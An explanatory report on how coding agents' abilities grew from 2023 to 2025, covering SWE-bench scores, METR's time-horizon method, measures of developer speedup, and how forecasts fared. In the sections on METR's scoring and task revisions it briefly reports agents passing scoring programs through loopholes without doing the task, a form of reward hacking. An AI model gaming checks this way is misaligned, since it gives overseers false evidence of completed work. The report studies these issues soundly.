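# AI agents' progress on software tasks from 2023 to 2025, and whether it points to faster software development

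## What coding agents are and what counts as a speedup

A coding agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop with tools that let it read files, write and run code, and react to the results without a person at each step. Between 2023 and 2025, the best agents went from completing programming tasks that take a skilled person minutes to completing tasks that take hours. Many people predict from this progress that software development will soon go much faster. They may be right, but the progress comes from agents working on test problems, while the prediction is about people and companies producing software, and "faster" means something different in each case.

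### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing between requests. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, turns it into an agent. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a deliberately small agent called Ark as a teaching example. Ark has 1,471 lines of Python, 18 of which form its central loop.

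In each round of the loop, the harness sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a little reasoning and a single request: list the files in a folder, read one of them, search for a phrase, run the project's tests, or finish. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record and sends everything again. The loop stops when the model's reply contains a finished change to the code, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. Commercial agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work the same way with more tools, and some agents can run any command that a programmer could type into a terminal. The user decides how closely to supervise. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from approving each action by hand to letting the harness accept all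 of them.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models without the loop. It gave them real bug reports from code bases that averaged 438,000 lines, far more than the models could take in at once. A search program picked out files that seemed to match the report, and the model then wrote its change in one go. When the selected files were limited to 27,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text), the search program missed every file that needed changing in almost half the cases. A model given the wrong files had no way to recover, whereas an agent can search again when a file turns out to be irrelevant. An agent can also run its own code and use the error message.

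Robbes and colleagues call the model the biggest contributor to an agent's ability, and Valente's experience with Ark fits. Two smaller open models often failed to keep to Ark's reply format or to produce usable changes, while with a commercial model, gpt-5.4-mini, Ark solved 8 of 10 test tasks. The harness matters too. The model in Ark sometimes proposed changes to files it had never opened, and Valente had to add an instruction against this to the system prompt. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that an update to the harness can change which tools an agent has and when its loop ends, even if the model stays the same. A benchmark score or a measured speedup therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a study that names only the model gives an incomplete description of what it measured.

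### How tests decide whether a task is done

Benchmarks for agents mostly settle this question automatically with tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its output. The best-known example is SWE-bench. To build it, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base, which others review before accepting) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human programmer's change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

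To score a model's attempt, the benchmark applies the model's change to the code base and runs the tests that the human's change fixed. It also runs other tests, a median of 51, to check that existing functionality still works. The attempt counts only if all the tests pass. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) notes that these tests are hidden from the model, so if an agent runs a project's tests while it works, they are a different set from the tests that decide its score.

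This way of scoring is a large part of why so much of the evidence on AI agents concerns software. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein pointed out that it is hard to write a program that verifies whether a piece of fiction is good. Rein works at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come with clear instructions, need no outside knowledge of the project, and mostly have a right answer that a computer can check. METR uses them to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. Most paid programming is less tidy, and passing a test doesn't show whether a colleague could read the code or would want to maintain it.

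### From autocomplete to agents that work alone

"AI coding tool" has meant different things from year to year. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the first widely used tool to June 2022, when GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, launched Copilot. Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers began to paste code into a chat window and paste the answers back. In September 2023, Copilot and the code editor Cursor moved the chat into the editor.

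Coding agents appeared in research papers before they became everyday products in early 2025. With these products, a developer describes a task and watches while the agent edits several files, runs the tests and tries again. The developer approves the changes and remains responsible for them. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced an agent that works alone. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would a colleague, and the agent works on a remote machine to produce a draft pull request. These two types of agent are no longer clearly separate, because people use Claude Code and Codex both ways.

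Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that coding agents leave in files and change records. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026, with rapid growth from March 2025 onward. Developers can switch off some of these traces, so the search missed some use.

Demirer and colleagues observe that most published productivity estimates concern autocomplete and chat. A 2023 result about a tool that finishes lines of code is weak evidence about a tool that returns a whole pull request, whether the result was a speedup or a slowdown.

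### Four meanings of "faster"

The narrowest meaning of "speedup" is less time per task. It is also the cleanest to measure, provided the task is fixed in advance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which developers listed their tasks before chance decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the tasks were listed first, AI could not change what counted as a task.

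Time per task and the amount of code each developer produces can change independently. A developer who finishes a day's work by noon may spend the afternoon on extra testing, more careful review or fixing old code. Jellyfish, a company that sells data on engineering teams, gives this as one reason why gains in coding speed seem to disappear. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can also lead developers to write longer code that does the same job, or to split one piece of work into several pull requests, which raises the number of lines or pull requests without any gain in productivity.

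More code per developer does not necessarily mean more finished software per firm, since people still have to review the code, fit it together and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent made 180% more commits (a commit is a recorded bundle of related changes) but only 30% more releases. Jellyfish reports a similar gap from a preliminary paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton on 500 companies, which found that coding got faster but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly. Review is an obvious possible bottleneck. At the single firm studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. This makes merged pull requests a less reliable measure of output, because a firm can also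 raise the number by checking less.

Finally, a firm can finish more software without getting more value per dollar. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. AI also adds to the firm's costs. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends, a strict definition but one that whoever pays would find hard to dispute. If a firm's software becomes worth 20% more but its total spending on salaries and AI rises by 25%, its productivity falls to 1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96 of what it was.

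### Time saved and speedup

Even the narrowest meaning causes confusion, because researchers report it on different scales. *Time saved* is the percentage by which AI shortens a task, and it is negative if the task takes longer. *Speedup* is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so that 1 means no change and 2 means twice as fast. One follows from the other:

speedup = 1 / (1 − time saved)

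In the trial by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speedup of 1 / 1.19 = 0.84. In a later trial that METR (2026) reported in February, developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1 / 0.82 = 1.22.

| Time with AI, relative to time without | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | −19% | 0.84 |
| The same | 0% | 1.00 |
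| 18% less | 18% | 1.22 |
| 50% less | 50% | 2.00 |
| 80% less | 80% | 5.00 |
| 90% less | 90% | 10.00 |

Each additional percentage point of time saved raises the speedup by more than the last. Going from 80% to 90% saved doubles the speedup, while going from nothing to 10% saved raises it only to 1.11. The word "speedup" is also used loosely. Becker and colleagues say they use it for a percentage change in time, so METR's February report gives "a speedup of -18%" for work that got quicker. A headline that programmers were "55% faster" could mean a speedup of 1.55 or, if it refers to time saved, 2.22.

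The speedup also depends on whether it is measured on the tasks people did before AI or the tasks they do with it. METR (2026), in a May note on task substitution, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The original tasks now take six hours, a speedup of 8 / 6 = 1.33. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, though, they produce four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speedup is 12 / 8 = 1.5. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

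The old list gives the lowest speedup because it leaves out the benefit of shifting effort toward work that AI has sped up, and the new list gives the highest because it includes hours that nobody would have spent without AI. The gap widens quickly as the tools improve. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the speedup is 1.67 on the old list, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new list. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it faster. Epoch AI, a research group, allows for such work when it estimates how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

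METR's ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and plan their day accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this, and mistakenly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. So the ordering is better as a warning about speedups that people report from their current work than as a reliable way to set bounds on the true value.

### The question at the end of 2025

By December 2025, the time horizon of the best agents reached almost five hours, after years of doubling roughly every seven months. Yet the trial by Becker and colleagues found that experienced developers worked more slowly with the AI tools available in spring 2025. These findings raise the question of whether the growth in what agents could complete was good reason to expect large speedups soon, and in which of the four senses. They also raise the question of whether anyone could predict when a given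 team, firm or laboratory would see a gain.

Evidence from 2026 can test the answers because people committed to them before the evidence came in. Agents that work alone had been on the market for more than half a year by then, and Jellyfish describes 2025 as the year companies adopted the tools and 2026 as the year they had to work out the return. Two problems make the evidence hard to interpret. First, in METR's second trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the data probably left out the tasks on which AI helps most. Second, the models kept improving, so a gain in 2026 may come from better agents or from firms having learned to use the agents of 2025. To predict when it will see a gain itself, a firm needs to know which of these is the cause.

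## What agents could complete, 2023 to 2025

People who expect large speedups soon and people who doubt them mostly accept the same measurements of what agents can do. The two they rely on most are the share of real bug reports that agents resolve in SWE-bench and METR's time horizon. Both rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, though exactly how steeply depends on which tasks and people the researchers chose and which curves they fitted.

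### Scores on SWE-bench

Human programmers fixed the issues in SWE-bench with fairly small changes, averaging 33 lines in one or two files. Even so, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the issues when a search program chose its files. It still resolved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the programmers had changed, so file selection was only part of the problem.

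Agents did much better, and the top ones had reached 20% on SWE-bench by August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Better harnesses made a big difference. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 resolved 2.7% with an early search-based harness and 28.3% with a later one, CodeR.

OpenAI also concluded that the benchmark understated what agents could do, because some tasks were close to impossible. In one, the bug report describes a function in the library scikit-learn that ignores one of its options. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a warning, with exactly the expected wording, that the option will be removed in a later version. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the agent never sees.

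To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to discard it. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution, and discarded 68.3% in all. OpenAI thinks this was probably too strict. It assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original tasks.

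| Date | Score | Task set |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% (Claude 2, no agent loop) | Original |
| August 2024 | 20% (top agents) | Original |
| August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | Verified |
| April 2025 | about 64% (best model) | Verified |
| August 2025 | about 75% (best model) | Verified |
| November 2025 | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Verified |

The scores for April and August 2025 come from tdko, a forum commenter who was checking a forecast against events, and the last score is the one Anthropic announced with the model. The table as a whole somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the switch to Verified doubled GPT-4o's score without any change to the model. The rise within Verified, from 33% to 81% in fifteen months, isn't affected by that switch, but it mixes scores from different harnesses. That is presumably why SWE-bench now has a default leaderboard on which every model runs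 in the same harness. Verified also has defects, and the research group Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

The Verified tasks are short, though. OpenAI's developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Resolving 81% of them, or even all of them, therefore doesn't show whether an agent could do a day's work. Once agents get close to 100%, the benchmark also can't distinguish a good one from a much better one.

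### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure has no built-in maximum, as long as someone can keep finding longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, starting with a collection of 170 tasks of very different lengths. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task requires the agent to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a slow tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

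METR then timed paid professionals doing the tasks, mostly with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average. The paper draws on more than 800 of their attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. For the 21 tasks with no usable human time, its researchers estimated one.

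These people came to each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer or a new hire would. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. So what METR calls a "one-hour task" takes a capable outsider an hour, but perhaps only a few minutes for someone who knows the code well.

If several people completed the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. For two people who needed 30 minutes and 2 hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean gives equal weight to taking twice as long as usual and taking half as long, which suits data in which people's times differ by multiples. It also reduces the effect of one very slow attempt.

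METR ran each agent about eight times on each task for the original paper and now runs it six times. It scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For its eight-hour machine-learning tasks, this is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also look for attempts in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. Because many tasks are closely related, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated ones.

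### From passes and failures to one number

METR now has, for each agent, a list of tasks with their human times and the share of attempts that passed. It fits a curve to this list:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The fitted values of *a* and *b* are those that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. A higher *a* means a more capable agent at any given task length, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(*a*/*b*).

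A hypothetical agent with a time horizon of 60 minutes and *b* = 0.536 has *a* = 0.536 × log₂(60) = 3.17. On a 10-minute task, its log-odds of success are 3.17 − 0.536 × log₂(10) = 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80% of the time. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than 60 minutes, so the log-odds are −2 × 0.536 = −1.07, and the agent succeeds about a quarter of the time.

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
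|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.39 | 80.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.54 | 63.1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.00 | 50.0% |
| 2 hours | −0.54 | 36.9% |
| 4 hours | −1.07 | 25.5% |
| 8 hours | −1.61 | 16.7% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This "one-hour agent" completes 80% of ten-minute tasks and one in six eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 10 minutes, a sixth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

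In the paper, the two horizons grew at almost the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days, so the choice between them hardly affects the trend. The choice matters a good deal to anyone deciding which tasks to give an agent. A firm that wants an agent to succeed 80% of the time should use the shorter horizon. There is no figure for 99% reliability, because METR would need far more very short tasks to measure it.

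A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with some of its failures, but would waste money on the many tasks it fails every time.

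A time horizon of five hours describes how hard a task an agent can do. The other common mistake is to read it as the time the agent spends working. METR (2026) published a note in January, by one of the paper's main authors, partly to correct this. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, since they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. Working out how much time an agent saves also requires knowing how long the instructions and the checking take.

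### The estimates for 2023 to 2025

In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and re-estimated 14 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which left 228. Many of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or a loophole that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. These are five of the new estimates, with METR's intervals:

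| Model | Released | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

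The last figure is 89 times the first. No plausible error in the individual estimates could explain that increase, since the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than 20 times the top of the interval for GPT-4. Differences between neighboring rows are less certain. For example, the intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlap so much that the table alone is weak evidence about the size of the gap between them.

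METR computes the intervals by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and repeating the fit each time, so the intervals mostly reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite. A suite that is too easy raises the estimates for all the models together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

The revision shows how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 changed less, from 289 minutes (the "almost five hours" people quoted in December 2025) to 320. METR switched to a different system for running the agents at the same time, but found that this explains only a small part of the changes.

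The figures in the table predate a correction METR made on March 3, 2026. Until then, its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves too strongly, so all the curves came out a little too flat. This tended to lower weak models' 50% horizons and raised those of strong models. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, its horizon would be 256 minutes, which is well inside its interval.

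Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so only twice. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. Still, the drop in repeated actions fits the way agents work. They run in a loop, so they gain a lot from a model that notices its mistakes and tries something else.

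### How fast the horizon doubled

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, using models from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, to o3. With later models included, the doubling time since 2019 is about 196 days. Starting the line later gives a much shorter doubling time.

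| Models released | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the newer figure for the whole period uses the old estimates for those models. People argue over these numbers because they imply very different growth rates, as the last column shows. All three rows describe the same steady-looking climb, but extending the bottom row's trend gives almost five times as much growth in a year as extending the top row's.

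The first and last rows of the table of estimates allow a rough check of the doubling time. The estimates rise from 3.6 minutes for GPT-4's November 2023 version to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is log₂(320 / 3.6) = 6.47 doublings. The models came out 749 days apart, so the doubling time is about 749 / 6.47 = 116 days. Cutting Claude Opus 4.5's estimate by the full 20% for the March correction, and leaving GPT-4's unchanged, lengthens it to 122 days.

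That calculation uses two models and ignores those in between, so its result depends heavily on the starting point. The first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an estimated horizon of 3.5 minutes, practically the same as its successor's. Starting there adds 237 days but hardly any growth, which lengthens the doubling time to 151 days. The best horizons barely changed during 2023 and then rose quickly, so a later starting date gives a faster trend. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether this is a lasting acceleration or a catch-up after a flat year.

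Some of the apparent acceleration also comes from the new suite, which lowered the old models' estimates and raised the recent ones. METR thinks the tasks it added probably differ slightly from the original ones in their mix of difficulty. That difference is a reason for caution about the drop from 165 to 131 days, since both figures cover nearly the same models.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates from OpenAI's developers of how long each fix would take. The horizon on those tasks doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. They suspect the time estimates are inaccurate, because the developers assumed an engineer who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code. An outsider might need longer, especially on the easier fixes. If so, the horizons for early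 models, which could only do easy fixes, would be too short, and the growth from there would look too fast.

Statisticians have raised further doubts about the scale itself. For instance, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

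### Readings from 2026

METR's task suite was too easy to measure the next models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's corrected estimate of its time horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do, and none longer than 30 hours, so it provided little evidence of where the model's success rate would drop below half. A handful of tasks could change the estimate substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, it is 7 hours 11 minutes. The model's 80% time horizon was only a little over an hour.

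On January 14, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she allowed for a possible acceleration. By March 5 she considered her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. A measurement above that limit can show that a model is very capable, but not whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 60.

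METR responded with a new task suite, which it presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgment. The models did worse on the open-ended tasks but kept improving on those with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

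That is a doubling time of about 110 days, near the fast end of METR's interval for the trend since 2023 and slower than the 89 days it had measured since 2024. It also fits reasonably well with the rise from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to 40 hours, a 7.5-fold increase, or almost three doublings, within a year. Forty hours was also the optimistic end of Cotra's forecast.

The comparison uses two different task suites, and the human times for the longer tasks, unlike those for the short ones, are mostly estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates. When METR checked such estimates against people's actual times on other tasks, about one in five was off by more than a factor of four.

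## The case that the trend points to large speedups soon

People who expect large speedups soon mostly argue from the growth in time horizons, in four steps:

1. The tasks that agents can complete have been getting exponentially longer for years.
2. The growth comes mainly from more computing power and more training on tasks that a program can check, and AI companies keep adding both.
3. Once agents can do longer tasks, people can hand over larger pieces of work whole and spend less of their own time on each.
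4. AI also speeds up the research that leads to better AI, which keeps the growth going or makes it faster.

The link from capability to productivity depends on the claim about handing over whole pieces of work. Without that claim, the argument gives reason to expect better agents, but not any particular saving of time. The claim about AI research also depends on it, because AI can speed up that research only by saving researchers' time or doing their work.

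### The trend and its causes

Kwa and colleagues published the trend in March 2025 and extrapolated it. With horizons doubling every seven months, they expected that within five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Even if all the measured horizons were ten times too long, agents would reach that point only about two years later, after another log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues did not forecast productivity. They wrote that the best agents could not yet carry out substantial projects alone, and that it was unclear how growth in capability would translate into effects outside the benchmarks.

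In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), also from that March, Anthropic's chief executive said he expected the growth to continue because AI systems get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when companies train them with more computation and data. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, yet companies were raising their spending about tenfold a year. He was 70% to 80% confident that within two to four years models would do anything a remote worker can, including tasks that take months.

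Much of the hope for coding rests on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an automatic way to judge success, which software tests provide. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train largely through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

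### Handing over whole tasks

A simple model shows what the claim about delegation requires. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours. With an agent, the person spends *h* hours writing instructions and checking the result, and does other work while the agent runs. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the task by hand. On average the person spends *h* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours, so

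speedup = *T* / (*h* + (1 − *p*)*T*) = 1 / (*h*/*T* + 1 − *p*)

Longer tasks raise the speedup by shrinking *h*/*T*, as long as *h* doesn't grow in step with *T*. Some hypothetical values:

| Human time | Instructions and checking | Speedup at 50% success | Speedup at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 8 hours | 30 minutes | 1.78 | 3.81 |
| 40 hours | 30 minutes | 1.95 | 4.71 |
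| 40 hours | 10 hours | 1.33 | 2.22 |

In this model, an agent that fails half the time can at most double a person's speed, however long the tasks are. If checking takes a quarter of the time the task would have taken by hand, moving from one-hour to forty-hour tasks brings no further gain. The argument therefore depends on quick checking and better reliability as well as longer horizons.

Cotra suggests that long projects may be easier to delegate than they look, because they can be split into parts. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, since each step depends on the result of the last, but a team with a good design document can work on parts of a month-long project in parallel. She suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make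 progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work. Splitting six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole project might take two months, and in the model above that time counts toward *h* if a person does the splitting.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) provides the most striking evidence that delegating work to agents can take little human time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization, gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low, and he had to nudge the agents when they stopped too early, but the initial guidance took well under 1% of the time a person would have needed to do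 the work.

Greenblatt chose projects that are easy to check. An agent can write its own tests and keep improving the software against them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. He also tried a hard AI research task, on which the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and at deciding which to pursue. Most AI research at the big companies requires expensive experiments or judgment, so Greenblatt tentatively guesses that excellent performance on easily checked tasks gives a moderate speedup, after which something else limits the companies' progress.

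### How the forecasts of capability turned out

The best-known forecast based on this argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Two of them later compared the predictions for 2025 with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026.

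Epoch AI scored a separate survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. The survey is a fair test of the optimistic view because half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. In August 2025, Greenblatt predicted in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that horizons would double about every 170 days and reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. At that pace, GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes would have grown to roughly 15 hours by November 2026, or 23 hours starting from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes.

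| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Survey of 421 people | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Horizon of 15 to 23 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |
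| Cotra, March 2026 | Horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |

The SWE-bench forecasts were too high. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best score to rise from 72% by 13 percentage points within months, but it rose by 2.5. On other benchmarks, the best scores met or exceeded the survey respondents' forecasts. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

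Forecasts of time horizons, by contrast, were mostly too low. Cotra abandoned her January median forecast within two months, after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's suite at least some of the time. Her revised forecast now looks too high, although the year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks. Greenblatt has also conceded that he was too pessimistic. He had expected horizons on large, easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but by spring 2026 he thought 20 times was closer.

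How accurate AI 2027 has been on time horizons depends on which projection is compared with the actual trend. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model that matched the scenario. It had grown at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they published at the time, which contained an error.

Most of these misses are small in calendar time. The gap between Cotra's 24 hours and the observed 40 is log₂(40 / 24) = 0.74 doublings, or less than three months at the recent doubling time of 110 days. The gap between 40 and 100 hours is less than five months. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2025 would have had a good idea of what agents could do a year later.

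### How the forecasts of speedup turned out

Speedup has been much harder to forecast. AI 2027 predicts that AI will make the software side of AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the gain at the time of the February grading was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. In a comment for the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, one of its forecasters blamed the starting value. They wrote AI 2027 before METR's trial found a slowdown, and they assumed too large a speedup for early 2025. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed for the start of the year. That is a reasonable defense of their growth rate, but it also means that well-informed forecasters were wrong by most of a year about a speedup they thought was already happening.

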